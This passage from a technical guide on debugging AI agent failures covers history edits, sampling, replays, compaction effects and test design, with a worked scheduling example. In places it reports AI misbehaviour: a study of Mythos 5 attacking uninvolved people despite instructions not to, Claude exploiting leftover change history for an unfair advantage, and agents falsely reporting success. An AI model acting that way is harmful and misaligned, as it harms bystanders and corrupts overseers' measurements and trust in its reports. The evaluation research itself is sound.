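An unsuccessful correction doesn't show that the original step was right either. The replacement action may have been wrong, or the run may contain two independent mistakes, so that correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure. This may explain some of the five failures that no model could repair.

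A repair can get a perfect score while the fault remains. Suppose the developer replays the booking that put Tom's meeting at 8:00 and changes it to 9:30. The score would probably be near +100, even though the misleading note would still be in `memories.md`.

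## Whether the fault lies in the decision or in the history before it

The assistant may have booked Tom at 8:00 because it ignored the user's rule against meetings before nine, or because it had only the misleading note about Priya. If it ignored the rule, the developer should change something that affects the booking decision, such as the instructions or the model. If it had only the note, the developer should fix the step several turns earlier where the assistant wrote the note or the software summarised the conversation.

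Reading the full input to the step is sometimes enough to locate the fault. If the model broke a rule that it was never given, the fault lies in the history. But a long history may contain both the rule and a misleading note, and reading it won't show which one influenced the model. To find out, the developer has to change one of them and sample the decision again.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on the agent's history should run this kind of test. Of the 41 papers on agent failures in their reading list, at most three did so by restoring a working situation partway through a run and letting the same agent continue. Language models made that count from notes on the papers, so it is only a rough guide.

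### Four ways to edit a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of edit. Each changes only the text that the model receives, not the agent or the world around it.

The most direct edit is to repair the history. In the saved history from just before the booking, the developer changes the note to "no meetings before nine" and samples the next step 30 times. If the assistant books 8:00 in 28 samples with the original note but in only one with the corrected note, the note caused the error, and the model decides well when it has the right information. If it books 8:00 just as often with the corrected note, the model is probably deciding badly. The correction should restore only the user's rule, because a note that said "book Tom at 9:30" would leave the model nothing to decide.

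*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attacked people who had no part in a security test. In the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run with simulated tools and found that up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

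More than one repair may work. Restoring the user's original message to the history would probably prevent the 8:00 booking even if the misleading note stayed. A successful repair therefore shows that a change there is enough, and the developer can still choose between better notes and better summaries.

Another edit changes who appears to have stated a rule. Suppose `memories.md` contains the correct rule and the assistant books 8:00 anyway. The developer moves the rule, unchanged, from that file into a user message. If the assistant now books 9:30, it can apply the rule but gives it too little weight when the rule comes from memory. The developer could fix this by telling the model that entries in the file are the user's own instructions.

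A history can also cause errors just by being long. If the rule is sixty messages back, the developer can test for this by keeping the rule and replacing the other messages with neutral text of the same length, such as routine requests that went well. If the assistant then books 9:30, something in the original messages misled it. If it still books 8:00, but books 9:30 once the developer removes the neutral text, the length probably caused the error, and shortening the history would help more than correcting it.

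Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a similar experiment, *The Memory Curse* (2026), in which models played 80 rounds of a game that tests cooperation. Replacing all but two of the rounds in the history with artificial records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. The number of rounds stayed the same, so the content of the history must have made the difference. But the artificial records also gave the model an example to follow, so the replacement wasn't neutral.

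Finally, the developer can take a history that the assistant handles correctly and insert a controlled error, in this case by replacing the correct rule with the note about Priya. If the assistant starts booking 8:00, that change is enough to cause the mistake. Sinha and colleagues did the same with wrong answers in a running total. Inserting the note shows whether it would cause trouble in other conversations, whereas a repair shows only whether one particular failure depended on it.

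Inserting material into an agent's history doesn't always have much effect. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave agents parts of earlier runs before starting them on a scientific task. Parts of failed runs had little effect on success rates. On tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as training a model to predict a property, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results. On harder tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run, so a cleaner history wouldn't solve their problem.

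Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed but not run an experiment that would compare error content, apparent speaker and length in the same situations. They estimate that 288 situations, with three runs for each version of the history, would reliably reveal only differences of at least 8 to 10 percentage points. By the same calculation, 30 samples of each version would reliably reveal a difference of about 36 points when the rates are near 50%. A developer with few samples should therefore act only on large differences. Sampling a version with a harmless rewording of the same line also helps, because any edit may shift a model's choices a little.

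### The same claim from a different speaker

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat an error differently when it seems to come from somebody else. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning on a maths or logic problem. For each setting, they kept 30 problems in which the model carried on without correcting the claim, then asked the model to check its reasoning and point out any mistake. In the other conditions, they first repeated the claim, character for character, as a user's message, a tool result or an entry in memory.

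The experiment covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and problem type. In ten of the 12, at least one of these changes made the model significantly more likely to reject the claim explicitly. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 points. The table gives the maths results for two models. "Rejected" means the model named the claim as wrong, and "correct" means its final answer was right.

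| Where the claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B rejected | Qwen2.5-72B correct | Llama-3.3-70B rejected | Llama-3.3-70B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Repeated by the user | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Repeated by a tool | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Repeated in memory | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. Qwen rejected the claim 23.3% of the time when Chen and colleagues repeated it inside the model's own reasoning, compared with 70.0% when the copy was in memory. Putting the copy in plain brackets raised the rate to 33.3%, so setting the claim apart accounted for some of the difference.

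None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant. The models usually worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so the apparent speaker mainly affected whether they mentioned it. An agent that never comments on an error in a log may therefore still have noticed it. The experiment also gives no reason to expect that relabelling messages will make an agent finish more tasks.

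Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, inserting wrong claims into problems that a model had solved correctly. Qwen adopted the claim 83% of the time when it was placed in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or memory. When the researchers told the model to treat the memory as true and not to check it, it adopted the claim 70% of the time.

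The scheduling assistant is closer to this last condition, because a memory file of preferences is useful only if the assistant treats it as correct. The assistant also can't recalculate a preference as it can a sum. Once the user's original wording is gone, nothing in the history contradicts the note about Priya. The assistant could still ask whether the rule covers Tom, and a developer might reasonably protect against a bad history by changing the decision, so that the assistant asks before booking anything that early.

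The effect may be smaller in current agents. Most models in the study were old, and those trained to reason at length often rejected the claim without relabelling. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 did so every time. The problems were also short, with no calendar or files that an uncorrected error could damage.

### When a summary replaces the history

Compaction routinely edits the history of many long-running agents. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in AppWorld's simulated apps, using MiniMax-M3 both as the agent and to write the summaries. They went back to 590 points where a new summary had replaced recent messages. From each point, they ran the agent several times with the recent messages intact and several times with the summary. Each of the 4,640 runs lasted up to five actions.

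On the first action, the summary led to 0.108 more blocked or failed actions per run. The agent also repeated more of its earlier calls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran the analysis and found a total of about half an extra blocked or repeated action per run over the five actions. They point out that Min and colleagues rebuilt each situation by repeating the recorded commands but never measured whether the resulting situations matched.

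Min and colleagues also ran a single-step version of the experiment, which avoids most of that problem because it samples actions without carrying them out. At each decision, they sampled 24 actions with the full history and 24 with each altered one. They then measured how far the choices differed:

*d* = ½ Σ |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|

Here *P*(*a*) is how often the agent chooses action *a* with the full history, and *Q*(*a*) is how often it does so with the altered one. The result is 0 if the choices are equally frequent in both cases and 1 if they never overlap. After a correction for sampling noise, the averages were:

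| What followed the previous summary | Difference from full history |
|---|---|
| The recent messages, word for word | 0.149 |
| A new summary that takes in the recent messages | 0.233 |
| Nothing, with the recent messages left out | 0.289 |

So summarising the recent messages was better than deleting them, but it kept only about 40% of the benefit of leaving them intact.

Missing facts can't be the whole explanation. Min and colleagues also sampled the last decision of each run, where the agent should finish. At the tightest limit on the history's length, the agent finished in 44.6% of samples with a summary, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% with only the most recent messages. The agent finished most often with the recent messages, even though they contained less about the earlier work.

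Min and colleagues suggest that a summary can leave an agent unable to track its progress. They acknowledge that they haven't fully separated three possible causes: the summary may omit something, distort it, or include it in a form that the agent doesn't use. A developer can separate them in a given case by reading the summary. If a fact is missing or wrong, the developer can add or correct it and sample again to see whether it mattered. If the fact is there and correct, the agent is failing to use it, and the developer can try changing how the summary presents it or how the agent makes the decision.

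The strongest evidence that the summaries were at fault is that revising the instructions for writing them raised the agent's success rate. Min and colleagues left the agent unchanged and had a model revise the instructions using pairs of better and worse summaries. On 168 test tasks, success rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% for an agent that kept its full history. With another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, the same revised instructions raised success from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it achieved with its full history. Most of Kimi's extra failures when working from summaries therefore came from how it had summarised its work.

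These agents had a limit of 4,096 tokens, far below that of current models, so they lost their original messages much sooner than a typical agent would. The harm may also be uneven across summaries. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that most summaries added a little extra work and a small number caused nearly all the severe damage. When an agent fails after several compactions, it makes sense to look for one bad summary before redesigning the whole process.

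### Damage outside the text

Correcting the history doesn't undo any damage to files, databases or calendars. Suppose the assistant had relied on the misleading note to book three other people at 8:00 before the user asked about Tom. After the developer corrects the note, those meetings are still on the calendar. If the assistant looks at the calendar, it may conclude that the user makes exceptions and book Tom at 8:00 too. The developer would then wrongly decide that the note hadn't mattered.

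Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this combination "off-support", meaning that the edited history and the damaged world wouldn't occur together in a real run. The memory file creates a smaller version of the same problem. If the developer corrects only the prompt, the old note comes back from `memories.md` in the next turn. That doesn't matter for a test of one decision, but for a longer replay the developer has to correct the file as well.

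Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, show how much damage an agent can leave outside its history. They collected 100 series of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. Seven models worked through each series under three conditions:

- The project already contained the correct fixes for all earlier bugs, written by people.
- The project contained the agent's own earlier fixes, and the agent started each bug with a new conversation.
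- The project contained the agent's own fixes, and the agent also kept its earlier conversation.

Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier code. Keeping the conversation raised the second figure only to 36.9%. A better record of earlier work doesn't fix the code itself, although GPT-5.5 gained 4.6 points from keeping the conversation.

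GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2% of first bugs and 75.9% of third bugs when it started from correct code, so the later bugs weren't harder in themselves. When it started from its own code, it fixed 62.5% of first bugs but only 28.2% of third bugs.

Jin and colleagues looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs, all from agents that kept their full history within each conversation. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code, so the researchers attribute these failures to the inherited code. Some may be due to chance, since an agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. But chance can't explain the overall drop, because all 21 combinations of model and setup did worse on their own code. The drop may be smaller in ordinary projects, because the researchers kept only series in which another model could fix more than half of the bugs from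 correct code.

To measure the full effect of an early mistake, a developer has to correct the text and the world together. Write *S*(*h*, *w*) for the success rate with history *h* and world *w*, and *h*′ and *w*′ for the repaired versions. Editing only the text measures

*S*(*h*′, *w*) − *S*(*h*, *w*)

while the full effect of the mistake is

*S*(*h*′, *w*′) − *S*(*h*, *w*)

The simplest way to get a matching pair is to replay the run from just before the mistake. For Tom's meeting, this means going back to the second turn, replacing the misleading note with the right one, and rerunning everything that followed. A replay takes many more model calls than editing one line and sampling one step, and it requires restoring the situation exactly. Editing the line is good enough when the mistake changed only what the model reads.

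Even a careful replay may trace a failure to a step that nobody would call a mistake. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an agent fixed a bug by changing the two files named in the bug report. The original programmers had also reorganised three other files, and a later fix failed because it depended on that work. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some bug reports contain no hint of what later tests will require. In such a case, the first fix made the change described in the report and the later one was correct in what it covered, so the developer would have to change the task description rather than either decision.

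## Choosing the level when an agent fails

A developer investigating a failure usually has a bad result and a log, but doesn't know which decision to test, or whether any decision was at fault. The procedure below begins with checks that need few new runs. It then uses full turns to measure the failure, single steps to test suspected decisions, and replays to confirm a cause. Whole conversations come last because they take the most resources to run. None of the studies above compares this order with another, so the order is based on the resources each method needs and the failures it can miss.

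### Rule out the tools, the data and the grader

A fault in the tools, the data or the grader spoils every later test. If the calendar returns the wrong free times, thirty samples of the booking decision show only how the assistant responds to wrong times.

The grader is the easiest part to check. It should pass a correct result the developer made by hand and fail a run in which the agent did nothing. Canale and Soulis ran both checks on 720 generated tasks before paying for any agent runs. The task's wording also has to match what the grader requires. Anthropic reports that METR found tasks in its benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal.

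Tool faults are harder to recognise because they can look like bad reasoning. *Teaching Coding Agents to do Spreadsheets* (Campos, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a valid formula but gets an error because the program that calculates it doesn't support a function it uses. The agent then tries to repair the correct formula. Someone reading the conversation would think the agent was confused, so the developer has to check whether each tool returned what it should have.

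Campos co-founded Witan Labs, whose benchmark of spreadsheet tasks is a well-known case of this problem. According to Moreira, fixing a single extraction bug raised the team's score from 50% to 73%. If so, nearly half of the original failures had nothing to do with the agent's decisions. The case shows that a data bug can make an agent look weak, but the size of this bug's effect is uncertain. In the talk, Campos describes a rise from about 50% to 74% after the team replaced some fifteen tools with one scripting tool. According to notes published with the talk, the team credited the extraction fix with a separate early gain and also changed its tasks over time.

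Each run should also start from a clean copy of the environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the change history left by earlier attempts. Moreira recommends recording whether each run finished, crashed or timed out, so that the grader doesn't count a timeout as bad reasoning.

### Repeat the turn, then read the logs

The next move is to run the same request several times from the same starting situation, which shows whether the failure recurs and gives a failure rate to compare with after a fix. Many failures don't recur. When Canale and Soulis retried 124 failed runs twice each, 46 didn't fail again. When a rare failure involves an action that the agent can't undo, sampling the suspect step from the original log makes more sense than waiting for another full run to fail.

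Repeated runs can also produce successes to compare with the failures. If every run fails, the task may be broken. Running a few related requests from the same situation shows how widely the problem occurs.

Reading logs closely is worthwhile only after that. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025), Husain and Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, advise a person who knows the subject to read at least 30 logs and note the first failure in each before accepting a model's suggestions. That person then groups the notes and counts each kind of failure. *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025), also on Husain's website, hamel.dev, suggests starting with what the user saw and turning to the tool calls only after finding something wrong.

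When there are many failures, a table can show where they cluster. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* on hamel.dev describes a table in which each row is the last stage that worked and each column is the stage where the run first failed. In its example, 12 failures occur between writing a database query and running it, and only two occur between another pair of stages.

Investigating a single complaint doesn't require thirty logs. The aim is to shortlist two or three suspect steps, because neither people nor models can reliably identify the decisive step by reading a log. A model can help make the shortlist when the log is long. Chase describes using one on runs of 150 steps and finding that an agent kept rereading the same file. A small change to the prompt fixed the problem.

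### Sample each suspect on two histories

Before replaying anything, the developer samples each suspect step about 20 times with its real history and 20 times with a corrected version. Sampling comes first because each sample takes one model call and has no side effects. Comparing the results also shows whether the agent made a bad decision or was working from bad information.

The repair has to be truthful. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this on 319 saved situations in which an agent filling in a plan had stored a wrong value. They left the wrong value in place and added the correct one to the history in one of two ways:

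- **A note:** a message in the user's role named the mistake, gave the correct value and explained that the wrong one was still stored.
- **A rewritten action:** the agent's own earlier call now appeared to have stored the correct value.

The models GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each situation, and the researchers measured the share of the next few unfinished entries they got right. The note raised this share to 66%, from 51% with a neutral message of the same length. The rewritten action lowered it to 44%, from 50% with the original history.

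If an agent reads that it has already stored the right value, it may see nothing left to fix. Pakhomov and colleagues can't confirm this explanation, because the two edits also differed in who seemed to be speaking and where the text appeared. Most runs also used all 24 allowed steps, so the step limit may have affected the gap.

A second experiment varied both the agent's history and the actual state of the database. After an agent tried to change a database, the researchers told it that the change had succeeded or failed, and independently set whether the change was really there. Reporting success rather than failure lowered the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28% when the change was missing, but raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was there. The pattern was clear in six of eight models.

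A single-step test can miss this kind of damage because it stops before the agent acts on the false record. A developer should therefore correct the agent's information without implying that the agent has already undone its mistakes.

### Replay to the end, with a placebo

For each suspected step that sampling hasn't ruled out, the developer runs corrected and placebo replays to see whether the correction makes the whole turn succeed. When the error has reached a file or database, the correction has to change the stored data as well as the prompt.

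Replays come after sampling because they take more calls and need a faithful copy of the world.

### Go back to the conversation if the information is old

If the bad information came from an earlier turn, fixing the current turn leaves the source of the error in place. A quick test can show whether earlier turns matter. In hamel.dev's example, a shopping bot gives the wrong return policy in the fourth turn, so the developer asks about the same product's return window in a fresh conversation. If the bot still gets it wrong, the earlier turns aren't needed to explain the failure.

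If the fresh version passes several times, something in the earlier turns probably contributes to the failure. The developer can find the step that added that information to the history and examine it next. The developer needs a complete multi-turn run only when the failure depends on how several turns interact.

### A worked case

The figures in this case are invented. The assistant has booked Tom at 8:00 again. The user had asked for no meetings before nine, but compaction has removed that request, and `memories.md` contains only the rule about Priya.

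1. **Check the tools and grader.** The calendar returns the right free slots. The grader passes an event that the developer creates by hand at 9:30 and fails an empty calendar.
2. **Repeat the turn.** From the situation just before Tom's request, the developer runs that request and nine others, ten times each. The assistant fails 40 of the 100 turns. Four requests for an early slot account for 36 of those failures, and Tom's fails in nine of its ten runs.
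3. **Read the logs and choose a suspect.** In the failed runs, the search returns 8:00 and 9:30, and the assistant books 8:00. The search was correct, so the booking is the suspect.
4. **Sample the booking.** It is wrong in 18 of 20 samples on the real history. When the developer changes the note to "no meetings before nine", it is wrong in 1 of 20. The model decides well with the right note, so the fault lies upstream.
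5. **Replay the turn.** The developer restores the calendar and history to the start of Tom's turn, and corrects the stored note, which the software then copies into the prompt. The assistant succeeds in 16 of 20 replays. With the original note, it succeeds in 3 of 20.
6. **Go back to the note.** The assistant wrote it in the second turn. The developer freezes the history just before that step and samples it 20 times, and in 12 of them the assistant limits the rule to Priya. The instructions for saving preferences need to change.

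The gain from correcting the memory is

16/20 − 3/20 = 80% − 15% = 65 percentage points

With only 20 replays on each side, the true gain could plausibly be from about 35 to 80 points, but even 35 points is large. The four remaining failures are worth checking for a second fault, because the booking was wrong in only 1 of 20 samples with the correct note.

If the booking had been wrong in 18 of 20 samples on both histories, correcting the note would have made no difference. The developer would first check that the new note had reached the model and that nothing else in the history contradicted it, such as several existing meetings at 8:00. If neither was the problem, the fault would probably lie in the booking decision, and correcting the memory file would be unlikely to help. The instructions might tell the assistant always to take the earliest slot, or the model might give the file too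 little weight.

If the assistant had limited the rule to Priya in only 1 of 20 samples, the original note would look like a rare error. New instructions might not prevent it, so the developer could instead have the assistant read each new rule back to the user before saving it.

### Where to start for each symptom

When the symptom is distinctive, a developer who has checked the tools and the grader can often go straight to one level.

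| Symptom | First level to try | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Single-step | How often the agent picks it again from the same history |
| False report of success | Full-turn | Whether the final state matches the reply |
| Endless loop | Single-step, from a history with two or three repeats | Whether the agent breaks out when the tool's reply is clear and correct |
| Early stop | Full-turn | Whether the model chose to stop or the software ended the run |
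| Forgotten preference | Single-step, with and without the preference restored | Whether the preference was missing or the agent ignored it |
| Failure only in long conversations | Multi-turn, with the same task in one message for comparison | Which turn introduced the problem |

When an agent falsely reports success, hamel.dev recommends separate checks on the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the state after the call. To cancel an order, for example, the agent should choose the cancellation tool, pass the right order number, get a successful response and change the order's status before it tells the customer that the order is cancelled. The first check that fails shows where to sample.

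Loops and early stops often come from the software around the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied that software while keeping the models the same. In the simplest setup, a run ended with an error when its history exceeded the model's limit. Shortening the history helped mainly by preventing these stops. The study's software also detects repeated identical calls and reminds the model to try something else, so a loop may mean that this safeguard is missing or its threshold is too high.

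A run that reaches its step limit hasn't necessarily failed at the task. Canale and Soulis had 31 such runs, and in 26 of them the agent had already completed the work. In those cases, the step to sample is the one where the agent should have stopped. An agent can also do nearly everything and leave out the last action. In 117 of Canale and Soulis's diagnoses, a model chose to replace the final step, and 90% of the resulting runs succeeded. The models chose that step when it looked like the problem, so this success rate is weak evidence about other failures, but it supports checking the last step first when the rest of the run looks complete.

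### What practitioners advise

LangChain and two independent practitioners, Husain and Shankar, agree on much of the order in which to use the levels. Moreira starts with full-turn tests because they give the most information per test, and adds the other levels as needed. Chase sees teams add single-step tests once an agent's design has settled. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar also start by asking whether the agent met the user's goal, then test individual steps in the workflows that fail most.

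Moreira and hamel.dev both leave multi-turn tests until late. Moreira calls them the hardest level to build, while hamel.dev's reason is that many failures seen in a conversation also occur without it. The second reason is more useful after a failure, because a developer can use a short test to check whether the failure occurs without the conversation.

LangChain's order is mainly for building a set of tests for a new agent. Someone with a complaint and a complete log already has a situation to test, and may have a single-step test within minutes even if the agent's design is still changing.

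Husain and Shankar put more weight on tracing the first upstream error. *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends improving early stages first because their errors spread to later ones. This works well when each stage passes its output to the next without going back, as in the database-query example. It works less well for agents that notice and repair their mistakes. Such repairs were common in Qi and colleagues' logs, so the first mistake may be harmless. The first mistake that the agent *didn't* repair is more likely to have caused the failure, and sampling and replay can then test whether it did.

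The advice conflicts more sharply on whether to write tests before anything has failed. Anthropic recommends building tests for planned abilities before the agent has them. hamel.dev's *AI Evals* generally advises against this, because nobody can predict most of the ways a model will fail. The disagreement matters less once a failure has happened, since Anthropic also recommends turning user-reported failures into tests.

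### Which test to keep

hamel.dev's rule is to keep the simplest test that still reproduces the failure. It should fail on the old version of the agent and pass on the fixed one.

In the worked case, that rules out the booking test on its original history. That history still contains the misleading note, so the test would keep failing after the developer had fixed the real problem. A single-step test of the decision to save the preference is the better guard. It passes if the new note covers all meetings. In a second version, the user should object only to early meetings with Priya, and the test should pass if the note applies only to her. Without the second version, the developer could get the assistant to pass by making it turn every preference into a general rule. Anthropic needed the same balance for web search, and tested questions that called for a search and questions that didn't.

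One longer test is also worth keeping, because the assistant may save the right note but not use it. This test sends the message about early meetings, forces compaction, sends the request for Tom's meeting and checks the calendar. It would still work if a redesign replaced the memory file.

Moreira and Anthropic expect tests that guard against old failures to pass nearly every time. hamel.dev suggests running a test less often, or retiring it, if it always passes. Whether to keep such a test can depend on its cost. A cheap check for a serious failure is worth keeping even if it never fails again, but an expensive one is worth keeping only if its benefits justify the upkeep.

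### What each level costs

The table shows the resources needed to run each kind of test 20 times in the worked case, assuming three steps in Tom's turn and four in the turn before.

| Test | Cost to run | Main upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 20 model calls | Updating saved histories when tools, instructions or models change |
| Full-turn | 60 model calls and 40 tool calls | Keeping a resettable calendar and correct expected results |
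| Multi-turn, with a script | 140 model calls and 100 tool calls, plus compaction | Keeping the calendar, the expected results and a script that still makes sense |
| Replay with placebo | 120 model calls and 80 tool calls | Little, if the developer uses it only once |

The cost gap is larger for agents that take hundreds of steps, and a user simulator adds its own model calls. A developer would normally run a replay only to confirm the cause of a failure, then save a cheaper test for it.

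The grader can take more work than the runs. According to hamel.dev, a model judge needs more than 100 examples labelled by people, and weekly maintenance. Code that checks a tool's name or a calendar entry needs neither. A full-turn test that reads the calendar may therefore be easier to maintain than a single-step test that needs a judge to decide whether a note is good enough. In the worked case, the developer can avoid the judge by giving each new note to the assistant with a request for an early slot, then checking the time it picks. This doubles the number of model calls but needs no labels.

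Moreira recommends running cheap code-based checks on every change to the agent and saving model judges for versions close to release. Chase suggests storing model replies to avoid paying for the same call twice when repeating a test. Developers should use the stored replies only when neither the agent nor the test has changed, and never to fill out a set of 20 samples.

Staff time may be the largest expense. Husain and Shankar report that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on their own projects, with most of it spent on understanding failures. They don't break that figure down by the three levels. None of these practitioners has published how many hours or how much money each level takes to maintain, so a team has to keep its own record of how often each test breaks and how often it finds a real fault.
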